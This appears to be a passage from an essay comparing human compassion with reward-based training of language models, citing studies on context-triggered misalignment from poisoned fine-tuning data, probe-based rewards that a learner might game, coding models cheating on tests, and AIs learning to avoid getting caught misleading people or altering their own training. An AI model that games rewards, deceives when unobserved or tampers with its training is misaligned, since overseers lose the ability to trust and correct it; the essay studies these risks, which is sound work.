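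This complicates Turner's account, because designers would need to know what a learner has in mind, and here the model's statements did not reliably show this. People's statements about why they care may be no more reliable.

The prompts may also hide some of the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question was how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent were when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Similarly, after training with prompts that describe bad behaviour as acceptable, a prompt of a similar form could set off misconduct even if it meant the opposite.

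Dubiński and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, without reward. The effect was weaker but still present when the examples came from the model itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. What the models learned looks most like a shard, because it was too broad to be a habit of poisoning fish and too dependent on context to be a general wish to do harm. Good conduct could depend on context too, so a model trained to be honest about health may have gaps in its honesty that 19 tests didn't reveal.

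### Rewards that come from inside a model

All these rewards depended on what a model wrote. Researchers can also read some of a model's concepts from its internal activity and use them as the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) did this with Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up.

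A stronger model with web search checked the factual claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers used its verdicts to train probes, small networks that estimate from Gemma's internal activity whether a claim is false or a correction is sound. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Another probe then judged the withdrawal or correction and supplied the main part of the reward. The probes relied on knowledge that Gemma couldn't readily express. Using them to pick the best of 256 attempts at each correction worked nearly 15 percentage points better than asking Gemma to grade the attempts.

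The complete system made 58 percent fewer false claims, but only 10 of those 58 points came from changes in what Gemma wrote by itself. The rest came from correcting its claims, mostly because a correction placed in the text made Gemma more careful afterwards. The reward depended only on how Gemma handled flagged claims, yet its first drafts also improved, which accounts for the 10 points. It made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't just learned to say less. It may have come to give more weight to whether a claim is true, or it may only have learned to avoid the kinds of claims it tends to get wrong.

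This reward resembles the kind Byrnes thinks people have, except that the probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text, not the activity of the model in training. In the earlier notation, Byrnes's human reward is *f*(*s*, *p*(*z*)), where *z* belongs to the learner's own world model. The main part of Gemma's reward is *g*(*y*), where *y* is the text it wrote. Two models that write the same sentence get the same reward, even if one writes it because it is true and the other because it will score well on the probe.

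*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) proposes a small reward model that scores the patterns of attention inside a language model as it reasons, and adds this score to the usual reward for the task. This comes closer to rewarding thoughts, although the aim is better reasoning, not care for anyone.

If a learner is rewarded based on a probe of its own internal activity, it might change that activity to earn more reward without changing its conduct. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the learner could influence the probe's reading only through what it wrote. Improving its corrections seems to have been easier for their model than exploiting the probe, but they accept that more training might change this.

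The frozen probe shares one feature with Byrnes's account of compassion. It learned while a reliable check was available, then stopped learning and kept supplying reward without one. Byrnes thinks the brain's detector for other people does much the same when they are absent.

### How people and language models differ

A language model has a concept of happiness before it receives its first reward, whereas a baby enjoys smiles before it has that concept. This order of learning gives language models an advantage, but they also have concepts of graders and tests, and reward could strengthen those instead.

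Innate social circuits are harder to replace. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. To explain why such rewards worry him, he imagines being offered a button that would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens, too far away for anyone ever to see. Pressing it would get his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. Byrnes would refuse, he thinks because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself immediately unpleasant, like stubbing a toe. An AI rewarded only for visible conduct gets no such penalty, so if it benefits from breaking a rule unnoticed, it learns that doing so is beneficial.

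Byrnes doesn't think that rewarding thoughts is enough to make an AI safe. Rewards for curiosity also depend on what a learner is thinking, and he expects them to make an AI less safe. His argument concerns a future kind of AI that learns more as the brain does, so the experiments on language models don't directly test it. Those experiments show that rewarding visible conduct can improve conduct well beyond the cases that earned reward, but they don't show how a model would behave if it were confident that nobody could ever find out.

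A commenter objected that we don't need aliens to test human compassion. The commenter argued that for most of history people accepted slavery though they saw slaves suffer every day, and that concern for everyone's suffering came largely from culture and argument. If so, a language model could absorb much of that concern from human writing without any innate circuit. The evidence on future generations fits this view, since people extended their concern by many generations after reading a few arguments. But the arguments may have built on an ordinary concern for others that those people already had and that a language model may lack.

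A grader's score resembles praise, but the models in these experiments got no reward for merely imagining a pleased grader. On Byrnes's account, people do get a reward from imagining someone's approval. Children also grow up among people who know them well and are hard to fool over many years, whereas a grader usually sees one answer.

Most of these experiments fixed the model before testing it, whereas people keep learning all their lives. Even when training continues, care may not fade as it would in a person. Jose and Stastny used GRPO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score of several attempts at the same problem. If the reward for being kind disappears, every attempt scores 0 and the baseline is also 0, so training leaves the kindness as it was. Training on other tasks could still erode it, because that changes the same network. A model's good conduct might therefore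 outlast a person's for reasons unrelated to how much either cares.

People and artificial systems also have different opportunities to game their rewards. People can't easily rewrite their own reward circuits, although some drugs come close. A coding model can already cheat on its tests, and a more capable system might be able to alter the software that trains it.

### Too little shaping and too much

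Byrnes thinks designers face trouble whether reward shapes an AI's desires briefly or for a long time. The longer it does, the more closely the desires match the reward, including its mistakes. An AI that learns from human feedback might eventually work out that it could force people to give good feedback. If the designers stop early, the desires may depend on accidents, such as what the AI learned first. In these terms, the CoinRun agents were shaped too little, since training on more levels with the coin elsewhere would have corrected them. The coding models that learned to cheat were shaped too much by a faulty reward.

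Byrnes doubts that an AI would learn what its designers meant before it discovers the mistakes, so they may not be able to stop training between the two. An AI that misleads someone gets a bad result when the person notices and becomes annoyed, so it would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people". OpenAI's results offer some hope, because rewarding honest answers about health reduced deception in other settings. But those tests could detect only deception that a grader could recognise.

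Stopping early also leaves an AI with desires built on vague concepts. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which is helpful in one sense and disrespectful in another. Byrnes argues that the concept of human flourishing seems to cover new cases well because when people ask whether something counts as flourishing, they are really asking whether it seems good to them. An AI without similar feelings would have only the pattern of past examples to go on.

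The commenter replied that Claude, Anthropic's language model, already reasons carefully about unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions it got from human writing and from its training. Byrnes had answered a similar point in a footnote, arguing that even strange science-fiction cases are familiar to a language model because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. He compared a really unfamiliar case to showing the modern world to an ancient Egyptian.

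Carlsmith is less troubled by strange motives. He notes that image-recognition systems make mistakes no person would make, yet are reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, he thinks an AI can follow instructions safely without sharing human values exactly, as long as it turns down the chances to seize power that it actually gets. AI systems often behave well in new situations, and he thinks people should learn as much from those cases as from the failures. Even so, he suspects that the systems' motives would look quite alien if we understood them, and he considers relying on such motives extremely dangerous in an AI smarter than people. For less capable systems, though, behaving safely in the situations they actually meet would be enough, even if their reasons looked nothing like compassion.
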